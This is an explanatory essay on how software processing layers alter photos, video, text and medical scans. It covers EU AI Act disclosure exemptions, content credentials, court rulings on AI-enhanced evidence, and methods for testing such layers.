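In The United Nations of Photography's *Photo Enhancement?* (2026), photographer and lecturer Grant Scott advises photographers who don't want their work mistaken for AI to stop enhancing it. That is reasonable advice for someone retouching drone pictures by hand. But Shull hadn't made the enhancements viewers saw in his video, and someone using a phone's standard camera can't avoid enhancement entirely.

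### The argument that everything has always been processed

Defenders of new processing often say that there was never an untouched original, and they are largely right. Software estimates two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph. Patsy Cline's producer made her sing lines again until they were right, and magazines airbrushed their covers for decades. People who ask for an unprocessed version usually want an older kind of processing. Recognising this also helps avoid the double standard of calling a long exposure honest and several merged exposures fake, even though both methods collect light over time.

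The long history of tone adjustment is no reason to trust software that can change a fact somebody needs. Masud and colleagues note that image forensics has mostly looked for tampering after capture and treated the camera's own output as trustworthy. Investigators could accept altered colours and tones because these don't change the characters on a number plate, but a generative zoom can.

The argument also doesn't address consent. Koskie recounts that Kate Winslet publicly objected in 2003 when the British edition of *GQ* narrowed her waist on its cover without asking her. Retouching was an old and familiar practice by then, but that didn't mean she had agreed to it. YouTube's comparison with smartphones doesn't address consent either, and its creators hadn't agreed to the changes.

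## Disclosure rules and the exemption for standard editing

If a law required a notice on everything processed by software, nearly every photograph and many emails would carry one. Lawmakers who want people to know about AI-made content therefore have to decide which processing is too ordinary to disclose. The European Union does this in Article 50(2) of its AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026.

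### Who has to mark what

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. If the system generates or alters sound, images, video or text, the provider has to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made or AI-altered, and give people a way to check. The mark can be invisible. Article 50(4) requires businesses and public bodies that use AI to put a visible label on deepfakes and on some texts about matters of public interest. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely private purposes doesn't have to label it, but the provider of the software still has to mark it.

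The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets these duties. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will use them as their main reference when checking companies, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *EU AI Act* (2026).

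Companies whose systems were already on the market had four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law granting this extension appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 24 July. Nobody has to mark content made before August. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible for AI built into the largest platforms, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

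Article 50 applies only to AI, and the Commission excludes the results of simple data processing. The article therefore probably doesn't cover a scanner that compares patches of a page, or a spreadsheet rule that recognises dates. If Xerox's machines turned a 65 into an 85 today, Article 50 would probably not require any mark.

Article 50(1), which is aimed mainly at chatbots, requires AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, but the Commission lists text autocompletion as exempt. Single words and other very short outputs also don't need to be marked under Article 50(2), so neither duty applies when a phone changes "Efa" to "Eva". It is less clear whether a ten-word suggestion is short enough to be exempt. The Commission also excludes an AI agent's intermediate steps, such as its reasoning. That makes sense for reasoning nobody sees, but less sense for the summaries that some chatbots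 write for people to read.

### How the marks work

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but companies can follow a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed it by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique is good enough and generally requires signatories to use two. One is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the content, which the company signs digitally so that tampering can be detected. The other is a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes throughout the content that people don't notice but a detector can find. Metadata can hold more detail, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot.

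Plain text can't carry metadata, which leaves only the watermark. A model can watermark its writing by slightly favouring certain words over equally good alternatives, according to a secret pattern. The detector needs many word choices to see the pattern, so the code requires a watermark only in text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. This excludes a 100-word email that AI has rewritten. Companies may also restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, so someone who receives a long report may not be allowed to check it.

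### Where standard editing ends

Article 50(2) makes two exceptions for light processing. The first is for AI that helps with standard editing, which the Commission defines as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The second is for AI that doesn't substantially alter the material it receives, or its meaning. For both, the Commission asks whether the change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. The table pairs some of its examples of changes that do and don't qualify.

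| Kind of content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling, minor polishing, translation | Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Light and colour | Minor brightening or colour correction, colourising a black-and-white picture | Changes extreme enough to alter the message, or a change to someone's skin colour |
| People and objects | Removing dust spots or red-eye, blurring faces | Removing, replacing or adding people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
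| Video and sound | Removing noise, rescaling a clip, limited stabilisation | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice, realistic footage of events that didn't happen |

If one program can make both kinds of change, the provider doesn't have to mark the minor ones.

The Commission widened the exemption during the summer. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the draft of 8 May would have required marks on AI translations and on black-and-white images that AI had colourised. After a consultation that ran until 3 June, the Commission listed both as exempt.

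The change for translation is sensible, since marking every translation would have put the same mark on a vast amount of faithful text. Colourising is harder to reconcile with the Commission's definition. A grey patch in an old photograph could have been red or green, so the software has to guess, and the guess is new content by any ordinary standard. People looking at a street scene from 1910 will probably realise that somebody added the colours later, but a historian trying to identify a uniform could still be misled.

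The exemption for translation also has an odd edge. Translated subtitles need no mark, but an AI dub that imitates the speaker's voice does.

### Four products and the exemption

Frame merging is the clearest case. Averaging exposures, as Google's HDR+ does, may not count as AI. Where AI is used, most of its edits are among the exempt examples, including noise removal, sharpening and small colour adjustments. The Commission requires a mark on composite images that change how they represent people or events, but HDR+ takes moving subjects almost entirely from one frame. Google's Best Take, a Pixel feature from 2023, is a more doubtful case. It combines several shots of a group so that everyone has a good expression, and the finished picture can show everyone smiling at once when they never did.

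Text needs no mark if a grammar tool only fixes its spelling, but it does if the tool rewrites a page in a new style. The cases in between are less clear. The Commission exempts "minor" polishing of style but requires a mark when a material change affects style, so text could need a mark or be exempt if a tool makes every sentence a little more formal. Models can also change the meaning when someone asks only for grammar fixes, as Claude Haiku did when it reversed a student's point about self-driving cars. An edit like that would no longer qualify as standard editing, but neither the company nor the student would know that the text needed a mark. If the company marked everything its model edited or generated to be safe, an essay with only its commas corrected would carry the same mark as one the model had written.

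Generative zoom is the hardest of the four. The Commission exempts sharpening, and even filling in pixels, when the aim is greater clarity, which is what people want from a zoom. But standard editing can't involve generating new content, and a model that draws fur on a distant deer does that. That leaves the exception for changes that aren't substantial. Plausible fur might qualify, and a manufacturer could argue that accurate craters don't change what a picture of the moon means, but a wrong letter on a licence plate surely does change the meaning.

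The Commission wants companies to assess this case by case. A phone can't do that, because its software can't detect which of its guesses are wrong. The safe course is to mark every picture that goes through the generative step, as Google already does.

The first problem with platform denoising is deciding who is responsible. The Commission doesn't impose these duties on platforms that only pass on other people's videos, although it encourages them to preserve marks. YouTube did more than pass videos on in 2025, when it ran its own software over creators' Shorts, and the Commission accepts that a very large platform can be a provider if it builds AI into its service. But noise removal, sharpening and rescaling are all on the exempt list, so if YouTube's description of its experiment was accurate, the processing would probably have needed no mark. TikTok's reshaping of people's jaws in 2021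 would be a different case if AI did it, because the Commission lists substantial changes to a face among the edits that need a mark.

A mark would have done little for Rhett Shull anyway. Article 50(2) requires a signal that software can read, but it doesn't require a company to ask creators before changing their work or to tell them afterwards.

### Similar lines in other rules

India's rules on synthetic content took effect on 20 February 2026 and have much the same exemption. The definition that SCC Online (2026) reproduces covers sound and pictures that someone has created or altered by computer so that they seem real, but not text. Freshfields lists routine or good-faith editing among the exclusions, provided it doesn't materially alter the substance, context or meaning. ThePrint (2026) reports that the ministry named noise reduction, colour adjustment and compression in its explanation.

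India also narrowed its rules between draft and final text. The October 2025 draft covered any AI-modified sound or pictures, but the final version leaves out photographs that a phone's camera app retouches automatically, according to LexisNexis. India has therefore addressed phone cameras more directly than the EU has. The licence plate is still in doubt, because the exclusion for editing doesn't apply when the edit changes the meaning. The Indian rules also refer to good faith, which concerns the editor's intentions, while the Commission mostly considers the effect of the edit. A company that invents detail by accident would therefore be better placed under the Indian wording.

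California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires hidden marks in AI-made images, video and sound, but not text, and has no list of exempt edits like the Commission's. A later amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply, and extended the law to cameras. Companies that make new phones and cameras for sale in the state from 2028 will have to offer a hidden record of which device took a picture and when. Britain has no equivalent marking duty, as Faegre Drinker notes, so a company selling the same app in London and Dublin has to mark its output only in Dublin.

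Academic publishers set their own disclosure rules for text. In 2025, Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, didn't require authors to declare AI copy-editing, meaning improvements to the readability, style and correctness of something a person wrote. This exemption covered changes of wording and tone, so it was broader than the Commission's idea of minor polishing. Elsevier exempted basic checks of spelling and grammar but asked authors to declare wider use of AI in writing. The same rewritten paragraph could therefore need a declaration at Elsevier but not at Springer Nature. Authors who are unsure may prefer to declare all AI use.

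In music, disclosure is mostly voluntary. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would display AI credits under a standard from DDEX, an industry body that sets formats for music data. Labels and distributors can state whether AI contributed to the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. This is more informative than a single "AI" tag, because listeners can tell an invented singer from a real one whose recording AI helped to mix. But pitch correction usually happens in post-production, and a record label that has tuned every vocal for 25 years may not think to report a newer, AI-based tuner.

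### Why the Pixel 10 labels every photograph

By contrast, the camera app on Google's Pixel 10, released in August 2025, attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph, including those that involve no generative AI. The credentials follow a standard called C2PA, named after the coalition of companies that develops it. The EU's code of practice doesn't name the standard, but IPTC (2026), a body that sets metadata standards for the news industry, thinks C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

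When someone takes a picture, the phone records how it made the file, calculates a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from Google lets other people's software check the signature. If somebody changes the picture without adding a new signed record, the fingerprint no longer matches. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that each key signs only one photograph, so that nobody can use the keys to link a picture someone posts anonymously to one they post under their own name. The phone also has a protected clock, so it can time-stamp photographs taken without a signal.

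Google labels ordinary photographs because labelling only some pictures can mislead people about the rest. Lynch and Hanna cite research in which people who saw labels on AI content wrongly assumed that unlabelled content was free of AI. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, a name Gordon Pennycook and colleagues gave it in 2020 after finding that warnings on some false headlines made people rate false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Google therefore wants to distinguish files that have verifiable proof of how they were made from files that don't, instead of dividing them into "AI" and "not AI".

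The reasoning is good, but it depends on most cameras taking part. As long as they don't, nearly all genuine photographs will lack proof, as the fakes do. Google Photos also preserves some of the old problem, in which the label appears only on AI edits. If a picture already has credentials, the app records any edit to it, with or without AI. If it has none, as with most photographs from older phones, the app adds credentials only when the owner uses an AI tool.

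Credentials can also get lost. When a platform compresses an uploaded picture, the data changes and the original signature no longer matches, so the platform has to sign a new record to keep the credentials valid. The EU's code encourages but doesn't require platforms that sign it to preserve the metadata. Viewers also have to look for the credentials, which Google Photos shows in its "About" panel. A friend scrolling through holiday pictures has no reason to open it.

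Even intact credentials don't establish that a photograph's details are accurate. They can show that a Pixel took the photograph and that its zoom used AI, but not which letters on a distant license plate the model inferred.

### Meta's "Made with AI" labels

The problem reached a much larger public in May 2024, when Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI". It relied partly on people declaring their use of AI and partly on signals that editing software had written into the files. Within weeks, photographers were complaining that the label appeared on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken about 40 years earlier. He told TechCrunch he suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool was the cause.

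PetaPixel tested the label and found that removing a speck with Photoshop's generative tool triggered it. Removing the same speck with older repair tools, which don't use generative AI, did not. Two photographs that looked alike could therefore be labeled differently because the photographers had used different tools.

Meta conceded in July 2024 that its labels didn't always match what people expected, and that minor retouching had triggered them. It changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label for edited pictures into a menu but kept it visible on pictures generated entirely by AI. That helped photographers, but it also hid the label on pictures in which AI had replaced somebody's face. The Commission wouldn't accept a label hidden in a menu from a business that has to disclose a deepfake.

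Adobe's software accurately recorded that somebody had used a generative tool, but Meta wrongly treated that record as a statement about the whole picture. Under Article 50(2), far more files will carry marks, and platforms could repeat the mistake by showing the same label on all of them. The exemption for removing dust spots should prevent some of this, since it covers almost exactly the edit that PetaPixel tested.

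AI labels tend to lower trust, so a photographer who had to label the removal of a speck could lose credibility over a trivial edit. People may also stop paying attention to labels if they see them on everything. But somebody harmed by an unlabelled change is usually worse off than a photographer whose work is wrongly labelled, because the photographer can dispute the label. A driver, for example, may never learn that software generated the letters on a licence plate in a photo.

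The two problems don't need the same remedy. Software could record a wide range of AI edits inside the file, where they wouldn't embarrass anyone, and platforms could keep visible labels for changes that affect what a picture shows. For this to work, the file has to record what kind of edit the software made. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to record this, giving object removal as an example, and allow detectors to show which part of a picture AI changed. Both measures are optional. If they were compulsory, a platform could treat the removal of a speck differently from the removal of a person. In a dispute over a licence plate, a court could see that a generative model had drawn the letters and that somebody should look for the earlier picture.

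## Ways to check a processing layer

Courts and hospitals sometimes have to ask what software did to a picture before they rely on it. They accept processed pictures, but expect whoever offers one to show that the processing can be trusted. Their experience suggests ways to check processing layers in ordinary products.

### Enlarged video in the Rittenhouse trial

In August 2020 Kyle Rittenhouse shot three people, killing two, during protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin. At his trial in November 2021, prosecutors wanted to enlarge drone video on an iPad to show that he had pointed his gun at protesters before one of them chased him. The defence objected that pinching the screen to zoom would add what the software "thinks is there". Engadget's *Rittenhouse defense incorrectly claims iPad pinch-to-zoom modifies footage* rejects that claim. Judge Bruce Schroeder told the prosecutors to prove that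 zooming was harmless and gave them 15 minutes to find an expert. They showed the video without enlarging it, and when they asked Rittenhouse whether his gun was raised in it, he replied that he couldn't see it.

The next day, according to CTV News, prosecutors offered a still from the drone video that James Armstrong of a state crime laboratory had enlarged. Armstrong testified that the software added pixels and that he couldn't say with certainty what colour they were. Schroeder admitted the picture, let the defence question Armstrong in front of the jury, and left the jurors to decide how much weight to give it. NBC Chicago's *Rittenhouse Trial Judge Allows Jury to Weigh “Pinch-to-Zoom” Enlarged Image Evidence* quotes his warning that if the method later proved unreliable, a conviction would "fall like a house of cards". The jury acquitted Rittenhouse, so there was no conviction to overturn.

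Every enlargement adds pixels, so Armstrong's admission was less serious than it sounds. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 200, a conventional program might put a 150 between them. Anyone with the original and the formula can repeat the calculation. Schroeder said he didn't understand the technology, but he was right that a phone's accurate zoom is not evidence that a different program is accurate. On the second day, unlike the first, the prosecutors had a witness who could answer questions about the software.

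### AI-enhanced video in State v. Puloka

In a triple-murder case in Washington state, the defence wanted to use enhanced video. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the defence hired a filmmaker to sharpen the blurry footage with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. Resch describes the hearing in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers. The filmmaker had no forensic training and didn't know what videos the developers had trained the software on or whether it used generative AI.

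The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the software had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, so the jury would have seen about 15 pixels added by software for each one the phone recorded. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels. More importantly, the expert said the program had added some information and removed some that was in the recording, by a method other analysts couldn't reproduce.

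On 29 March 2024 the judge excluded the AI-enhanced video. Washington courts require a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant specialists, and the judge decided that these were forensic video analysts, not video producers. He also thought the AI version would lead to "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" (SiliconANGLE, *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024). The jury saw the original video and convicted Joshua Puloka of the murders.

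The defence lost because it couldn't show that the details were reliable. Nobody at the hearing had to prove that a particular detail was false. This was a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, but Resch knew of no published American decision that had gone the other way by the end of 2025.

Resch also cites a 2024 mathematical result by Regev Cohen and colleagues, which shows that perfectly realistic restorations carry at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. For example, suppose a pixel's true brightness is equally likely to be 60 or 80. A program that outputs the average, 70, is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is 100. A program that has to produce a realistic value picks 60 or 80 at random and is wrong by 20 half the time, so its average squared error is 200. Its picture is sharper but less accurate on average.

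### Rules for AI evidence since 2024

The committee that drafts evidence rules for American federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. Under it, AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, so a party couldn't avoid questions about reliability by calling a technician who had only run the system. A revised draft in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would normally require an expert and advance notice to the other side. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

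The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft until technical experts had discussed it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a symposium scheduled for October was to consider whether courts needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

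The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under it, someone who claimed that generative AI had fabricated an item, even in part, would first have to present evidence. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. One reason for waiting was a survey in which only 15 federal judges reported dealing with deepfake issues. But judges can count only the disputes that reach them, and people rarely think to dispute a phone camera's default processing.

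Iowa's Supreme Court took a similar view of unsupported claims in a sexual abuse case that Brown (2026) describes in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand in a video. The defendant's lawyer argued that AI could have fabricated the video but offered no evidence that it had, and the court upheld the conviction. That seems right, since otherwise anyone could have a genuine recording excluded by mentioning deepfakes. But recognising a scene doesn't establish every detail in it. A witness could identify a street and a car in a zoomed photograph without knowing whether the letters on the licence plate were correct.

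Ontario's draft rules for civil cases would go further by letting a court require the party offering AI material to identify the system, its training data and its inputs, and to prove its reliability (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). Courts would presume that undisclosed AI-generated content was inadmissible. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, expected the revised text in November 2026. If the revised text covers processing inside cameras, people could break the disclosure rule without knowing that their phone had used AI.

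### Medical scans that software completes

An MRI scanner takes a long series of measurements, each of which contributes to the whole picture. Skipping most of them shortens the time a patient has to lie still in a narrow tube, but a conventional reconstruction then shows artefacts. AI trained on complete scans can estimate what is missing. In CT, a lower dose of X-rays exposes the patient to less radiation but makes a grainier picture, and the AI removes the grain. In both kinds of scan, the software could draw a blood vessel that isn't there or smooth away a small tumour.

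In the United States, manufacturers usually have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that such software is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. They typically submit measurements of phantoms, objects with a known internal structure, and radiologists' comparisons of the new pictures with conventional ones. They don't normally have to show that patients do better. A manufacturer needs another review if a change to the software could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved a plan that specifies the change and how the company will test it.

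The 2020 fastMRI challenge, run by researchers at New York University and Facebook, tested reconstruction software on brain scans. The organisers had complete measurements from 7,299 scans and held back 894 for the evaluation. They removed about three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements, asked teams to reconstruct the pictures, and compared the results with the complete scans. Radiologists judged the best entries. Matthew Muckley and the other organisers reported in 2021 that some reconstructions showed anatomy that wasn't there. One had a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal, and another had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled gap. These errors would be harder to find in a hospital using such software, because it would have no complete scan for comparison.

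Moderate acceleration has done well in tests of diagnosis. In a 2020 study by Michael Recht and colleagues at New York University, six radiologists examined knee scans from 108 patients. Replacing the standard pictures with ones that AI had reconstructed from about half as much data would have changed a clinical opinion no more than 4% of the time for any feature. All six radiologists thought the AI pictures looked better. In a 2023 study of 170 people, the scanner took fewer measurements from the start, rather than researchers discarding some afterwards, and the two kinds of picture were again equivalent for diagnosing knee problems.

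An image that looks better can also mislead. In 2022 Corey Jensen and colleagues scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each person had an ordinary CT scan and, during the same breath, one with 65% less radiation that AI reconstructed. Radiologists rated the AI images higher for quality. But of 65 spots half a centimetre across or smaller, they found 63 on the ordinary scans and only 47 on the AI ones. They found larger spots equally well on both. Because the study changed the dose and the software together, it doesn't prove that the software erased anything, but it does show that the software didn't make up for the missing radiation when the spots were small.

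In 2020, Vegard Antun and colleagues added small symbols and text to scans to test whether reconstruction networks would preserve them. Some networks blurred them away, and some produced worse pictures when they received more measurements than in training, although extra measurements should help. Mohammad Darestani and colleagues found in 2021 that older methods without any training were also sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen disturbances.

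### What phone owners and email users lack

The most useful safeguard courts and medical regulators have is a rule that assigns the burden of proof. Puloka's lawyers had to show that their video was reliable, and a scanner manufacturer has to justify its software to regulators before selling it. But when ibreakphotos doubted Samsung's moon pictures, they had to devise their own test.

Someone must also be accountable for the result. The filmmaker had to explain his work under questioning, and a manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that its device may have caused. But YouTube viewers didn't know whether the creator, the phone or the platform had changed a video.

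When processing introduces a mistake, courts can also exclude the evidence or reopen a decision that relied on it. Bontke (2026) reports in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence after judge relied on AI-generated victim* that an Arizona man who had shot another driver will get a new sentencing hearing because the judge relied on an AI-generated video of the dead man. That video was generated from scratch rather than enhanced from a recording, but the same court could reopen a sentence based on an altered photograph.

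These protections have gaps. A judge usually examines a picture only if somebody objects to it, so a court can overlook a default nobody knows about as easily as a phone's owner can. Radiologists can miss tiny spots in their comparisons, as Jensen's study showed. Makers of consumer software don't need to run a trial before every update, but they could use the same methods.

### What each method catches and misses

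**Known-input tests**, like Kriesel's page of digits, the blurred moon and the fastMRI challenge, should include unlikely content, such as a rare surname or a cost that breaks the pattern. Testers should also run each input several times, since Resch notes that the results of AI enhancement can vary between runs.

Testing with known inputs is the best way to find clean errors, but it misses situations the tester didn't think of and can mislead if the layer treats test material differently from real material. Software trained on human bodies may handle a plastic disc in a phantom differently from a tumour, and Samsung's camera enhances the moon only when it recognises one. Good tests therefore use realistic inputs and send them through the same route as customers' inputs.

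**Side-by-side comparison** with an unprocessed copy doesn't require predicting what will go wrong. Shull found the changes to his video this way. The comparison shows only that the two versions differ, and people may prefer the less accurate one, as Jensen's radiologists did. Asking people to find particular facts in each version is a better test than asking which they prefer.

**Keeping the original** settles disputes years later, though it doesn't alert anyone to an error. It doesn't require a second full-size file, as Masud and colleagues showed with 180 kilobytes. An earlier proposal from some of the same researchers stores a map of the pixels that AI may have invented. With the map, a court would know to doubt the letters on a licence plate but couldn't restore them.

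Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, proposes having a chip beside the camera's sensor sign each picture as soon as it exists. Because any later edit breaks the signature, viewers would have to compare the finished picture with the signed original. Kherraz accepts that this is a lot to ask of viewers and suggests that browsers could make the comparison easy. The proposal also depends on somebody keeping the signed original.

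**Change logs and update notices** help people connect a new fault with its cause. Resch advises lawyers to demand the software's version, its settings and, if the operator tried several settings and kept one result, an explanation. The explanation is worth requesting because someone who picks the most convincing of ten enhancements has influenced the evidence, even if the software worked normally each time. Logs leave out whatever the company didn't notice or didn't write down.

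**A working off switch** lets people avoid the processing and compare results with and without it. It has to turn off everything it appears to, which Excel's switch for date conversion doesn't always do. It also doesn't help people who are affected by the processing but don't control the switch, such as the person in a photograph or the recipient of an email.

**Testing the whole product after each update** catches faults that arise between parts, such as a chatbot's router passing a question to an unsuitable model, but it doesn't identify which part failed. The FDA's advance plans are a useful precedent because the company decides before an update how to test it and which results would stop the release.

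### An illustrative test for an email rewriter

Suppose a company wants its email program to rewrite every outgoing message unless the sender turns this off. The plan below is an illustration, and its numbers are reasonable choices rather than an established standard.

1. Collect 10,000 emails from volunteers who agree to their use. Include rare names, dialect, second-language English and plenty of sentences containing "not".
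2. For each email, list what has to survive: names, dates, amounts, what the sender agreed to or refused, and how certain the sender was.
3. Run each email through the finished product with its default settings.
4. Use a program to flag altered names and numbers, then have two people compare each result with its list. A third person settles disagreements.
5. Count a serious error whenever the recipient would believe or do something the sender didn't intend. The product passes with four or fewer.

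The pass mark comes from a limit of one serious error in 1,000 emails. If λ is the number of errors the test should produce on average, the chance of passing is approximately

P = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

One test runs a product on 10,000 emails and passes it if it makes no more than 4 errors. A product that makes one error in 1,000 emails would pass about 3% of the time, while one that makes one error in 5,000 would pass about 95% of the time. A smaller test of 3,000 emails with no errors allowed would pass the worse product about 5% of the time, but it would fail the better one about 45% of the time.

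One in 1,000 may still be too many. At that rate, someone who sends 20 emails each working day, or about 5,000 a year, would send about five with a changed meaning. A law firm might want a limit ten times stricter, which would take 100,000 emails to test in the same way. The product could also pass with a much higher error rate for one group. If 500 of the emails were in dialect and contained all four errors, the error rate for those writers would be 0.8%. The company should therefore test a separate full-sized sample for any group it has reason to worry about.

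The plan doesn't measure tone. Each sentence could pass this test even if the whole email exaggerated the sender's views, as the AI versions did in Röttger's experiments. To check tone, readers would have to rate the originals and the rewritten versions without knowing which was which.

### Cost, notices, secrets and harmless processing

At two minutes per email for each of two reviewers, the test would take about 670 hours, or 17 weeks of one person's work. A company with millions of customers has the staff for that, but a two-person developer can't do it every month. Automatic checks of names and numbers are easy to repeat, so people could read a smaller sample after minor updates and the whole set when the company replaces the model. A small developer could also save work by leaving the rewriter off until somebody asks for it, since people who ask for a rewrite at least have a reason to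 read the result.

Notices are a poor substitute for tests, as Xerox's customers discovered. A company can test without adding to the notices people already ignore. It can publish the results and the change log on a web page and interrupt people only when a particular change might matter, such as when a rewriter has altered an amount of money.

Companies can reasonably refuse to publish their code or training data, but a known-input test needs only permission to put material in and look at what comes out. The draft note to Rule 707 similarly suggests that a party could make up for a system being inexplicable by showing that it rarely makes mistakes, and tells judges to consider whether researchers can get a licence to study it. Resch cites an argument by the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that courts should use only systems people can inspect when somebody's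 liberty is at stake. Their argument is stronger for courts than for an email program, because a jury can't tell from a low error rate whether a particular licence plate is correct. Even in court, the original picture would probably settle that question better than the source code.

Most processing is harmless, and removing noise from a blue sky doesn't need a 10,000-picture trial. This is a reason to test some layers before others, but testing still matters because people who use a layer that is right 999 times in 1,000 have little reason to look for the one error.

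### Which layers to check first

The two most useful questions are how much harm a wrong result could do and whether it would look right. The table roughly ranks the layers in consumer and office products.

| Order | Layer | Possible harm | Would an error look right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Compression in office scanners | A wrong payment, measurement or dose | Yes |
| First | Generative zoom on text and faces | An accusation against the wrong person | Yes |
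| First | Default rewriting of messages | A promise or refusal reversed | Often |
| First | Hidden switches and filters in chatbots | Worse advice on health or security | Usually |
| Next | Spreadsheet conversions | Lost or corrupted data | Sometimes |
| Next | Autocorrect of names | Offence, or a misdirected message | Often |
| Next | Platform changes to video | Damage to the creator's reputation | Partly |
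| Last | Frame merging and pitch correction | Usually a disappointing picture or song | Often |

Frame merging probably affects more pictures than anything else on the list, but it comes last because software that combines real measurements has little opportunity to add false information. For most phones, photographing a few known scenes after each update would be enough to check it. Pitch correction would move up the list for a singing contest, and zoom would move down for a phone that did not sharpen text.

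The harm from a bad correction depends on how people use the result, which a manufacturer can't know in advance. A reasonable rule would be to test each feature for the most serious use that many customers are likely to make of it, whether or not the manufacturer advertises that use. People point phones at road signs and cars as well as wildlife, so tests of a zoom should include all three.
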